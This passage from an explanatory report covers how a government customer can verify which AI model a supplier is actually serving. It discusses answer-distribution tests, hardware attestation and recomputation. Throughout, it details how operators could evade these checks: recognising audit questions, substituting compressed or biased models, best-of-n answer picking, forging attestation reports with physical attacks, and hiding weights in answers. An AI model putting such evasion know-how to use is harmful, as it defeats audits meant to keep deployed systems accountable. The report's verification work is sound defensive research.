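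On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. Anthropic had said that it had no back door or remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog report that quotes the opinion, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". They also held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly restricts how customers use its product.

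On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The designation remains in force.

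The two courts disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Neither found that Anthropic could alter a deployed model, and both accepted that it could shape the next one. The California court didn't think this was an emergency, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version. The appeals court thought the Pentagon would eventually have to install one. Both points are correct, and they apply to any supplier of a model that the customer hosts. The supplier can still influence the model, but only by providing a new version.

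That means about 17 deliveries a year for the ministry if it accepts every release, but it can skip most of them. An army may badly need the newest model, but a two-year-old one might summarise tenders well enough. Keeping an old version protects the ministry from anything the company does later, but not from a preference already in the weights when it installed them.

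## Identifying a model from its answers

Only a customer that runs the model itself can have that protection. If the company won't let its weights leave its own data centre, the ministry can only send questions and read the answers. This is the weakest position for a verifier, but the answers can still help identify the model, because different models tend to answer the same question differently.

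Asking the model what it is doesn't work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four open models and compressed copies of them identity questions 500 times each. The answers revealed at most the model family and its developer, and the models answered direct questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. An operator can also dictate the answer. When the researchers added a hidden instruction telling three other companies' models that they were Meta's Llama, the models usually said they were.

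### Comparing two sets of answers

A better method uses the randomness in how a model selects tokens. The same question can produce a different answer each time, but the distribution of answers, meaning how often each one comes up, depends on the model's weights. The verifier puts the same questions to the service and to a copy of the model it trusts, then uses a two-sample test to check whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced this way of checking AI services.

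As a small example of their test, suppose the ministry asks the trusted copy and the service four times each for a random number between 1 and 100. The trusted copy answers 47, 47, 47 and 42, and the service answers 53 every time.

1. Compare the answers within each group. Four answers make six pairs. Three of the trusted copy's six pairs match, a rate of 0.5, and all six of the service's pairs match, a rate of 1.
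2. Compare the answers across the two groups. None of the 16 pairs matches, so the rate is 0.
3. Add the two rates from step 1 and subtract twice the rate from step 2, which gives 1.5. If one model had produced both groups, answers would match across the groups about as often as within them, and the score would be close to 0.
4. Work out how often chance alone would give such a high score. If one model produced all eight answers, it makes no difference which group each is in. There are 70 ways to deal them into two groups of four, and only 2 of the 70 score 1.5: the actual grouping, and the same grouping with the labels swapped.

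If the two models were the same, a result this extreme would occur about 3% of the time. By convention, anything below 5% counts as evidence of a difference.

Suppose the company had used the genuine model for one of the four questions, and that model had answered 47. The score would fall to 0.625, and 10 of the 70 groupings score at least that high. Chance would produce such a score 14% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a substitution. Using the genuine model for one question in four would have hidden the substitution in this sample, although a larger sample would probably have exposed it.

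Gao and colleagues used longer answers and scored each pair by counting the positions where both had the same token. They had models continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, ten times each, for up to 50 tokens. With 250 answers from each side, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of compression and watermarking, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

### Which changes show up

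Swapping in a completely different model is the easiest change to detect. Gao and colleagues compared 13 models with one another and detected every swap except between some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where the detection rate fell to about 75%.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, showed that one-word answers can identify a model. He asked 165 models for things like a random number, a favourite colour and a coin flip, in four languages and usually 30 times each. The 326,047 answers cost him $34.44. Models gave some answers far more often than others. For example, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times when asked for a number up to 100. Bruckner then split each model's answers into two halves, collected over the same period, and tested whether the halves matched each other and differed from those of other models. With the full set of questions, and the threshold set to make the two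 error rates equal, the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors. With about 120 questions, both rates rose to 10.6%.

Those are good results for the price, but an honest company checked weekly would fail about four times a year. Bruckner also had to leave out models that always reason before they answer, so his error rates don't apply to them.

Compression is harder to detect, especially when it is light. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used 100 questions that real people had put to ChatGPT. For each question, they got one answer from the service being tested and 100 from a trusted copy of the model. They scored every answer by how far down its tokens tended to be in the copy's list of likely next tokens, then ranked the service's answer among the copy's 100. If both are the same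 model, the service's answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so about ten of the service's 100 answers should fall in each tenth of the range. If too many land near one end, the models probably differ.

They ran 500 trials at each of many substitution rates, from 0% to 100% of answers, and averaged the detection rates. For copies that store each weight in half a byte, the average was between 39% and 64%, depending on the model. For copies that use a full byte, it was between 5% and 13%, and false alarms alone would produce 5%. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model, but these too could tell the original from a copy with one-byte weights only about as well as chance.

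This gives the ministry's supplier an easy way to cheat. The tests have a fair chance of catching the half-byte copy of its model, but they would probably miss a one-byte copy, which takes up 70 gigabytes and so still just fits on one 80-gigabyte chip instead of two. The ministry would then be paying for a model it wasn't getting, though it may not lose much, since Cai and colleagues found that light compression hardly changed most exam scores.

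Tests can detect even a small amount of fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples, and the test detected the change more than half the time after one pass through them. It did so even when the examples were computer code and the test questions came from Wikipedia. Zhu and colleagues detected fine-tuning on 500 examples, also within the first pass. However, nobody in these experiments was trying to hide the fine-tuning. A company that wanted its model to favour certain bidders could also train it to answer everything else as before, and a test can detect differences only on the questions it includes.

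The early tests failed when operators substituted another model only occasionally. In experiments with two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, Cai and colleagues found that when copies storing each weight in one byte supplied 20% of the answers, Gao's test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) has since made progress in distinguishing substitution from honest differences in sampling settings. Different settings make all of a service's answers slightly more or less probable under the trusted copy, while substitution produces a few very improbable answers. The test therefore finds the level of randomness that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that still stand out by more than three standard deviations. It flags the service if there are more of these than honest set-ups normally produce.

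With 200 questions, which cost less than 16 cents, the test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 real services that appeared honest. The detection rates for one claimed model, Qwen3.8-27B, show where the test performs poorly.

| Model that wrote 10% of the answers | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
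|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an older relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Previous release, run by an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, run by its developer | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows show the same model on different hosts, yet for longer answers the test often detected one and never the other. Some of what the test detects must therefore be how the host runs the model, not the model itself.

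### Mismatches in commercial services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used these tests to check 31 endpoints (each one model at one provider) that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and in some cases the difference was as large as it would be for a completely different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 for less than the developers charge, or in countries the developers don't serve. The researchers identified 17 of these services, used in 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven of the 24 answered more like some other model than the one advertised, and three more differed substantially from the official version. At two resellers, the model sold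 as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% of medical exam questions right through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers.

In a controlled trial, the identification method wrongly rejected 3% of honest services, so about one of the eleven failures would be due to chance. But anonymous individuals run 15 of the 17 resellers, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how a company that signs a contract with a government would behave.

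A mismatch also doesn't prove cheating. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that were supposedly serving the same model, and ten differed more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. He points out that updated weights or openly disclosed compression could explain the differences. Zhu and colleagues traced one apparent mismatch to a missing space at the start of every answer. When they restored the space, the detection rate of Gao's test fell from 100% to 21%.

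### How many questions to ask

The ministry can calculate roughly how many answers it needs to check. Suppose the operator substitutes a fraction p of its answers, and the ministry recognises each substituted answer with probability d. Each answer then exposes the operator with probability pd, and n answers detect the substitution with probability

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ.

This is the earlier formula for soundness, adjusted for an imperfect check. If p is 5% and d is 20%, then pd is 1%, and the ministry needs 299 questions for a 95% chance of detection. If it could recognise every substituted answer, 59 would be enough.

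Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) proved a version of this formula in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* and tested it on 17 commercial models by asking them for random digits. For pairs of models that differed clearly, the number of questions needed was roughly proportional to 1/p. Detection took about 64 questions when the substitute supplied 5% of the answers, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%.

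However, the formula assumes that honest answers hardly ever look suspicious. If the ministry checks 299 answers and fails the company for a single suspicious one, the false-alarm rate stays within 5% only if no more than about one honest answer in 6,000 looks suspicious. If the real figure is one in 100, the ministry has to count the suspicious answers and judge whether there are too many, which takes about 1,800 questions. An honest company would produce around 18 suspicious answers and a cheating one around 35. Rare substitution also takes many more questions to detect. Zhang, Zhang and Qin show that in such cases the number of questions grows with 1/p², so halving p roughly quadruples it.

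Even without false alarms, the ministry could not practically detect a state-backed operator that substitutes one answer in a million. With d at 20%, the 3 million checks calculated earlier rise to 15 million, and at 20,000 questions a day the ministry would need more than two years to send that many.

### When the operator recognises the test

In the formula, p is the rate of substitution among the answers the ministry checks. An evading operator, which recognises audit questions and sends them to the genuine model, makes p zero even if it substitutes every other answer. This isn't difficult. Cai and colleagues suggest that an operator could compare incoming questions with published test questions, including by similarity of meaning.

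Many identity tests are easy for an operator to recognise. Gao's test, for example, sends every question several times. Bruckner argues that his one-word questions look like everyday traffic and that an auditor can reword them endlessly, although he hasn't tested whether rewording affects the results. The questions may blend in on a public chatbot, but if a service's users normally summarise tenders, a hundred requests for a random colour will stand out in any wording. The obscure factual questions in *KBF* (2026), a test for resellers, would also stand out there, even though an auditor can keep replacing them with new ones.

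Zhu and colleagues chose ordinary questions and sent each one only once, which makes the test harder to spot. They acknowledge that they didn't try it on an operator that knew how it worked. Questions from public ChatGPT conversations would still look out of place at the ministry.

The best test questions are questions officials have already asked. The ministry can keep every question and answer, pick some at random each evening and check them against the trusted copy. The company can't recognise the test questions because the ministry picks them after the company has answered. Apart from chance, the rate of substitution in the audit is the same as in the whole service, as the formula requires. The audit also succeeds if the risk of being checked leads the company to answer every question honestly.

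Covert questions don't help much if the company chooses its targets carefully. Suppose 40 of the day's 20,000 questions are bid comparisons, and the company substitutes only those answers. Then p is 0.2%, and with d at 20% the ministry needs to check about 7,500 randomly chosen answers. If it checks only bid comparisons, p is 100% and it needs 14. The ministry should therefore concentrate its checks on the answers the company has most reason to distort. But if the company distorts only one comparison a year, the ministry would have a 20% chance of noticing even if it checked every one.

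The operator can also make substituted answers harder to recognise. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite research showing that someone can fine-tune a weaker model to fool this kind of test. More simply, the company could run the genuine model five times on each comparison and send the ministry the answer that most favours its preferred bidder. Because the claimed weights produced that answer, its wording need not look unusual, and it would almost certainly pass an identity test.

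### The need for a trusted copy

All these tests require answers from the genuine model for comparison. Anyone can download and run an open model, so Gao, Zhu and Mei could all use their own trusted copies. For private models, researchers usually compare a reseller's service with the developer's official one. This comparison can expose a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest developer. If the ministry's supplier developed the model, comparing its service with itself shows only whether the service has changed or differs between customers.

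A deposited copy of the weights solves this problem, though how much computation it takes depends on the test. Zhu's method takes 100 answers from the trusted copy for every answer from the service, so checking 299 answers would mean generating 29,900. Mei's method uses the copy only to score answers the service has already given. Scoring 200 answers took two to eight minutes on one chip, for models less than half the size of the ministry's.

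The company should deposit its sampling settings as well. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to various services with the randomness switched off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the same models. A verifier that doesn't know how an honest service is set up has to allow for many possible set-ups, and a substitute model's answers can fall within the range they produce. When Mei and colleagues made Gao's and Zhu's tests allow for up to 18 honest set-ups, neither detected 10% substitution. If the contract specifies one set-up, the ministry can treat much smaller differences as suspicious.

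The contract could also require the company to return the probability the model gave to each token. Cai and colleagues found these probabilities to be the strongest evidence available from software alone, because even light compression changes them. However, different chips and software also change them slightly. Many services don't provide the probabilities, and a company that recognises an audit question could still return genuine ones for that question.

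Hidden instructions are the main reason to deposit the full set-up. Researchers who audit resellers often want a test that is unaffected by such instructions, since many honest providers add their own. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies a model by which software tools it chooses to use in a given situation, and this choice rarely changes when a provider adds instructions. The test rejected all 630 mismatched pairs of models it was tried on. But it would probably pass a company that runs the right weights but adds a hidden instruction to favour bidders from its home country.

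The ministry needs a test that can detect added instructions. Zhu and colleagues detected hidden instructions to ignore safety rules 86% to 90% of the time, averaged over all substitution rates. Mei's test flagged a service that openly adds its own instructions in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. An instruction that affects only bid comparisons would be harder to detect, so the ministry would again have to test those answers specifically. If the approved instructions are on deposit, the ministry can run the trusted copy with the same instructions, and the company can't blame a mismatch on a harmless instruction it forgot to mention.

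## Attestation by the operator's hardware

Comparing answers can't catch a company that substitutes one answer in a million, because the ministry could never check enough of them. If the machine proved what it was running each time an official connected, the proof would cover every answer. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can produce this kind of evidence, as can recent Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation for AI models.

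The evidence comes from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even its operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor encrypts this part's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which software the protected part loaded. The main use for both so far is confidential computing, in which a customer rents a cloud company's machine without letting the company see the data. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the technology separates who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data.

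### How a chip reports what it loaded

One of the fullest descriptions of a working system is Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which covers the servers that summarise people's WhatsApp messages. They use AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs. If the ministry's supplier built its service the same way, a connection would go like this:

1. Each processor leaves the factory with its own secret. The chip combines the secret with the version numbers of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, to make a signing key. AMD issues a certificate for that key.
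2. When the protected part starts, the processor hashes the first software to go into it. This hash is the measurement. The measured software holds hashes for the next programs, checks each one before loading it, and so on up to the program that runs the model.
3. The ministry's computer asks to connect and sends a fresh random number. Software in the protected part makes a new pair of keys, one private and one public, and the private key never leaves.
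4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the firmware versions, and hashes that cover the public key and the random number.
5. The ministry's computer follows the certificates back to AMD's root key, which it already holds. It then checks that the random number is the one it sent, that the firmware is recent enough and that the measurement equals the expected value.
6. If everything matches, it uses the public key to set up an encrypted channel. Only the protected software has the private key, so the company's other machines can't read the question or fake the reply.

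The GPU has its own key and produces its own report, which the protected software checks before sending it any data.

Leaving out a single check can make the others ineffective. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several such mistakes in Meta's system, which Trail of Bits audited before launch. At first, the reports included no random number from the user, so someone who broke into one machine once could have reused its report indefinitely. WhatsApp also accepted the firmware version given in the report, although compromised old firmware could report a false version. Meta now takes the version from AMD's certificate.

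The expected value in step 5 must come from someone who has examined the software. An inspector who reads the source code must be able to build it and get the same measurement. Huawei's evaluation centre struggled with this for ten years. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress on reproducible builds but full reproducibility was still difficult.

### Bringing the weights into the measurement

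The processor takes its measurement at launch, but the weights usually load from disk afterwards, so an ordinary report doesn't cover them. The company could run exactly the software inspectors approved, load the compressed 35-gigabyte copy or a version fine-tuned to favour certain bidders, and still pass every check above.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in protected machines, describes how it closes this gap. It splits the weights file into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes the hashes in groups of 128, and repeats this until a single 32-byte root hash remains, which changes if any block changes. The ministry's 140-gigabyte file has about 34 million blocks, so four rounds of grouping are enough.

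Tinfoil puts the root hash in the start-up settings, which the processor measures. Part of the operating system, also measured, checks each block against the root hash as the machine reads it from disk, and rejects any that don't match. The report can therefore show, before the machine loads the weights, that it can't load any others. Checking each block as it is read also prevents the operator from passing a one-off check and then altering the disk. The hashes add 0.8% to storage, about 1.1 gigabytes for the ministry's model. Loading takes about 80% longer, but the model then answers at full speed.

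For a public model, anyone can compute the root hash from the published file. If the weights are private, a matching root shows an outsider only that they haven't changed. If the ministry has a copy deposited with a third party, that party can compute the root itself. If it matches, the inspectors' findings about the copy also apply to the weights the machine loaded.

The measurement also has to cover the serving stack and any add-on files. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them serious, and several came from data that the measurement left out. For example, the servers read some configuration files after the processor had taken its measurement. An insider at Meta could have used these files to run malicious code while the attestation reports stayed valid. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the problems fully and four partly, and chose to leave eight minor ones unfixed.

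Meta now records a hash of each model and hidden instruction but keeps the contents private. A user can confirm that Meta recorded the instruction in use, but can't read it. That isn't enough for the ministry, which needs the text itself on deposit because an instruction to favour home-country bidders could be recorded and confirmed in the same way.

### What a valid report proves

If the measurement covers all of this, a valid report proves that a genuine chip with stated firmware started one exact set of software, and that this software accepts only one exact set of weights and holds the key to the channel the official is using. The proof assumes that nobody has stolen the chip's signing key or broken into the protected part.

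Hardware attestation is much stronger evidence that the company is running the claimed weights than any comparison of answers. With an encrypted channel, it also stops the company from running the genuine model several times and sending the most convenient answer, which such comparisons miss. The company can't read the encrypted answers, so it can't choose between them unless the measured software does the choosing, and inspectors can check the software for that.

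The attestation report doesn't show that the software or the weights are harmless, since weights with a planted bias also get a valid report. It also doesn't rule out a later break-in. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the measurement describes the machine at launch, and someone who compromises the operating system afterwards could change the programs it runs.

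She also describes what she calls a "gaping hole" for anyone trying to monitor a whole data centre. The operator can start a second protected machine with a different model or no monitoring, and neither machine can detect the other. In her example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the operator hides 1% of the capacity. The hidden part does 10¹⁷ operations a second, so it reaches 10²⁴, a limit in one proposed AI treaty, in

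10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

The second machine is less of a problem for the ministry, which cares only about its own questions. If the ministry's software checks a report before every connection, an unapproved machine never receives a question it can read. But if officials use the company's ordinary website, the company decides where each question goes, and a valid report from one machine is no evidence about the machine that answered.

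### Public logs of software versions

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers, introduced in 2024, that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple records the measurement of every version of the server software in a public log, designed so that nobody can remove an entry without detection. An iPhone sends data only to servers whose measurement is in the log. Consumers can't inspect the software before using it, so Apple publishes it for researchers to examine.

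The log makes it risky to prepare a special version of the software for one victim, because the victim's phone will reject any version that Apple hasn't listed publicly. However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software after logging it. A company that released a new version every three weeks could run four versions in turn before outsiders could read the first.

Apple also hides who sent each request, so that an attacker who controls a few servers can't steer a particular person's requests to them. This protection works only if that person shares the service with many other users. A company that runs a separate service for one ministry already knows that the requests come from that ministry.

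Meta's log is weaker than Apple's. Meta describes it as a simple log without the tree of hashes that would let others detect tampering. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, maintains it. Google has a comparable service, Private AI Compute, but *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, calls Google's assurances difficult to verify.

These systems protect the privacy of people using Apple's, Meta's and Google's own products. A ministry buying access to a leading model needs something slightly different, and the developers have made less progress on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have published a design for running models confidentially. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has also committed to a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign each output as produced by particular weights. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* guesses that both OpenAI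 and Anthropic are building private services like Apple's.

Smaller companies already sell attested access to open models, with mixed results. *Is private inference real yet?*, a website that tests these services, found no attestation for one model that the provider Venice labeled as encrypted. The site also warns that a service can pass the site's tests and still have gaps.

### Testing a model without seeing it

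Attestation can also let the ministry and the company keep their test questions and weights secret from each other. Both put their secrets into a protected machine running software they have each approved.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that ran standard safety tests on Meta's open Llama 3.1 model. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried the idea in 2024, but only with a small public model and public data. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test in which both the model and the questions were confidential. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the test, which ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's commercial models, on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The auditing organisation AVERI used unpublished safety questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own questions.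 OpenMined, whose software coordinated the tests, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the questions or the responses, and the testers could not see the weights.

If the protection holds, this would stop an evasive operator from recognising the test. But the machines were in Google's own cloud, so the model's owner also physically controlled the hardware used to hide information from it. This kind of test also covers only the weights inside the machine. To know that officials get the same model, the ministry would have to find the same root hash in the live service's reports.

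### The cost in speed

The protection used to slow computation noticeably, but on new hardware it does so only slightly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work with the protection on and off on the same machine, which had Nvidia B200 GPUs and Intel processors.

| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering questions, one GPU | Under 1% |
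| Answering questions, four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Answering questions, eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Answering questions, badly configured | 30–40% |
| Training, eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The GPUs calculate as fast with the protection on as without it. Encrypting what passes between chips, including the commands that the processor sends to the GPU, adds delay. Each command took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. A test program that sent 181 commands separately for each step took 2.4 times as long with the protection on, but only 4% longer when it bundled them. Training is slower because the GPUs constantly exchange results.

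A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the ministry's model would fit on one. On the previous generation, it would need two GPUs, and Meta notes that the link between them is unencrypted. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that protection on the older hardware slowed a Llama model with 8 billion weights by under 7% and one with 70 billion by almost nothing. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company and did not test whether the protection is secure, but given their measurements, an operator would find it hard to refuse attestation on grounds of cost.

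### Who has to be trusted

Attestation replaces trust in the operator's word with trust in several other parties.

| Party | How it could defeat the check |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | Build a weakness into the chip, or keep copies of its keys |
| Whoever controls the maker's key servers | Certify a key that isn't in any genuine chip, or leave a stolen key valid |
| Author of the measured software | Include a hidden function that reviewers miss |
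| Whoever has physical custody | Take the signing key out of a chip |

The first two can produce valid reports about machines that don't exist. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at a blockchain company that uses these chips, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets, and that a government could order them to hand over keys. The author admits that this is speculative. Even so, the ministry should ask whether the operator and the chip maker answer to the same government. A Chinese company running American chips would find it hard to get the chip maker's help, while an American company under secret orders from Washington might not.

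If evidence about the software must come from two independent hardware vendors, one corrupt vendor is not enough to fake it. Apple has begun running some of its Private Cloud Compute service in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that, for parts that could leak users' data if compromised, this evidence comes from at least two independent vendors.

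### Forged reports

In 2025, researchers showed that physical custody is the weakest point by publishing three attacks that require physical access to a server: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The first two work on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail also works on the newer DDR5 machines that run most current confidential computing products.

| Attack | Published | Protection defeated | Equipment | Time |
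|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX, on DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR5 | About $1,000 | About 15 minutes |

Both let an attacker obtain a signing key and forge reports. The TEE.fail researchers forged a report with a meaningless measurement, and it passed Intel's checks at the highest level of trust. They did not need to break Nvidia's chips separately, because Nvidia's system relies on the processor's protection. With a stolen processor key, they could run AI workloads with no protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation (The Hacker News, 2025).

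The vendors don't plan to fix this. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that its products aren't meant to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same position and plans no firmware update. The blockchain engineer's essay adds that no software update could repair the memory encryption, so affected machines will stay vulnerable as long as they are in use.

Nobody can forge the signature by guessing, but a company with a stolen key passes every check, so the ministry loses the soundness that the mathematics seemed to offer. The company can sign reports naming the January weights while a compressed copy answers the questions on an ordinary machine, and the ministry can't tell these reports from genuine ones. If compression saves the company $1 million, equipment costing $1,000 won't discourage it, though the company would also need skilled staff willing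 to take part.

### Who holds the machines

An ordinary cloud customer needs to worry much less about these attacks. An outsider would have to get past the guards at a data centre, and a cloud company has little reason to attack its own customers. The ministry is in the worst position because the company that wants to deceive it owns the servers and employs the guards, so it can take a server apart without breaking in.

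Attestation was a poor fit for that situation even before TEE.fail. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential machines, as saying it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the parties one trusts. She thinks the technology is useful mainly for making it too expensive to force a cloud company to reveal customers' data. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of governing deployed AI systems. Fifteen already rest on commercial technology, but he judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself.

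If a third party holds the servers, the operator, who has a motive to forge reports, no longer has physical access to the hardware. Suppose a cloud company that both sides accept houses the servers, and the ministry's supplier can only send software to them. To tamper with the hardware, the supplier would have to bribe the company's staff or get someone past its guards. The company could still forge reports itself, but it has no stake in who wins a bridge contract. It should be based in a country that the supplier's government can't easily pressure.

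The ministry also needs evidence of where the chip is, which a standard report doesn't contain. According to the essay, anyone can download the firmware for Google's confidential machines, run it on similar hardware in a basement and get a report that looks the same. Microsoft and Amazon add their own signatures to show that a machine is in their cloud, although Amazon's version doesn't encrypt memory. Google does this only for a more restricted service, but was reportedly working on a broader version. Intel has published a standard way for any data centre to sign for the processors it holds, but had not released the tools when the essay appeared.

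A list of approved chips would serve the same purpose on a small scale. After the audit, Meta began publishing the identities of the processors it authorises. Apple keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware in its service. For its own servers, it photographs the components before sealing each machine, and an outside observer watches the later checks. The ministry could have the third party buy new servers directly from the manufacturer, record each processor's identity on arrival and reject reports from any other chip. The supplier should not handle the servers first, because it could copy a server's key if it had the machine for an hour.

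The ministry might prefer to hold the machines itself. It would then hardly need attestation, since its own staff could load the file. The company would need it instead, to make sure that its encrypted weights open only inside a protected machine. But the ministry would have physical access, and $1,000 of equipment might get it a model that cost millions to train. A neutral custodian protects both sides from this attack. If the company insists on keeping the servers, the ministry needs a check that doesn't rely on the servers' chips, such as repeating part of the computation on machines it trusts.

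## Recomputation and cryptographic proof

The ministry can check an answer by recomputing it on a machine it trusts, using the same weights, text and settings. This works no matter who made the company's chips or who guards them. But the trusted machine needs the weights, which the company may want to keep secret. A cryptographic proof would remove that need by letting the company show that an answer came from the weights it had committed to, without revealing them. Such proofs currently take far more computation than producing the answers does.

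### Committing before the ministry chooses

Suppose a third party holds the deposited 140-gigabyte file and has a machine to run it. Recomputation would then go like this:

1. The company commits to the weights, the hidden instructions and the settings by giving the ministry their hashes.
2. For every answer, the company records the full text that went into the model, the text that came out, the software version and the seed. The seed is a starting number from which the software generates its random choices, so the same seed always gives the same choices.
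3. Each evening the company hashes the day's 20,000 records and combines the hashes in pairs until one 32-byte root hash remains. It sends the root to the ministry.
4. The ministry picks some of the records at random.
5. The company gives those records to the third party, each with the 15 hashes that link it to the root.
6. The trusted machine repeats the computation and compares the results.

The company must send the root before it learns which records the ministry has picked. Otherwise it could cheat all day and then, for the chosen records only, look for a seed or setting that makes a false answer look genuine. Once it has sent the root, it can't alter a record unnoticed, so it needs a convincing record for every answer, including the thousands the ministry won't check.

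The ministry should also choose the seed and send it with the question. Otherwise the company could again run the genuine model with several seeds, send the most convenient answer, and pass recomputation by recording the seed that produced it.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for an AI company's own data centre. It is designed to detect an intruder who takes over a server and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in the wording of ordinary answers. A gateway logs every question, answer and seed, and an isolated server reruns a random sample of the questions. The check would also expose a substituted model, because it tests whether the claimed model would have produced each token.

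Checking an answer takes less work than generating it. A model generates one token at a time, but the verifier already has the whole answer and can feed it in with the question to get the model's probabilities at every position in a single pass. According to Rinberg and colleagues, chips are typically three to five times less efficient at generating short texts than at processing them. Feeding in the existing answer also keeps the comparison meaningful, because if the verifier's copy generated its own answer, one different token would change the text that followed and make every later token look wrong.

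### Why honest chips disagree

Even with the same seed, two machines running the same model correctly sometimes produce different text, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

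A chip running a language model adds up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the chip's design, its software and the batch, which is the group of requests it is processing together. The order can therefore change with how busy the service is. Rinberg and colleagues describe batch size as the most common source of these differences.

The effect on the probabilities is tiny and usually doesn't change which token the software picks. Suppose the model gives "bridge" a probability of 50%, "road" 30% and "tunnel" 20%, and the seed produces a number between 0 and 1. The software picks "bridge" if the number is below 0.5, "road" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "tunnel" if it is higher. If the number is 0.62, every honest machine picks "road". If it is 0.49999, a machine that computes the probability of "bridge" as 0.49998 picks "road", and one that computes it as exactly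 0.5 picks "bridge". In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, about 2% of tokens were close calls like this.

The verifier therefore needs a tolerance. Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely each token is under honest rounding with the recorded seed, and flag tokens whose likelihood falls below a threshold. They run the check on honest traffic to set a threshold that few honest tokens fall below. They also check whether each token was among the model's top candidates, since honest tokens nearly always are.

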